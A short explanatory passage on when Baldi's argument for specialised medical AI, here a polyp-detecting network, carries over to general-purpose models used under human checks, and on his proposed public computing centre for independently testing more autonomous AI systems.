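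A general-purpose model can also be used like a specialised one. A hospital could ask it to look for polyps, and if the hospital stored a fixed copy, tested it on its own videos and had a doctor check each box the model drew, Baldi's case for the specialised network would largely apply. It would no longer apply if the hospital let the same model choose which patients to examine, analyse the outcomes and write the paper. Baldi wanted independent scientists to be able to test systems with that much freedom. The public computing centre he proposed for this would have thousands of affiliated laboratories and a budget 10 to 100 times that of CERN.
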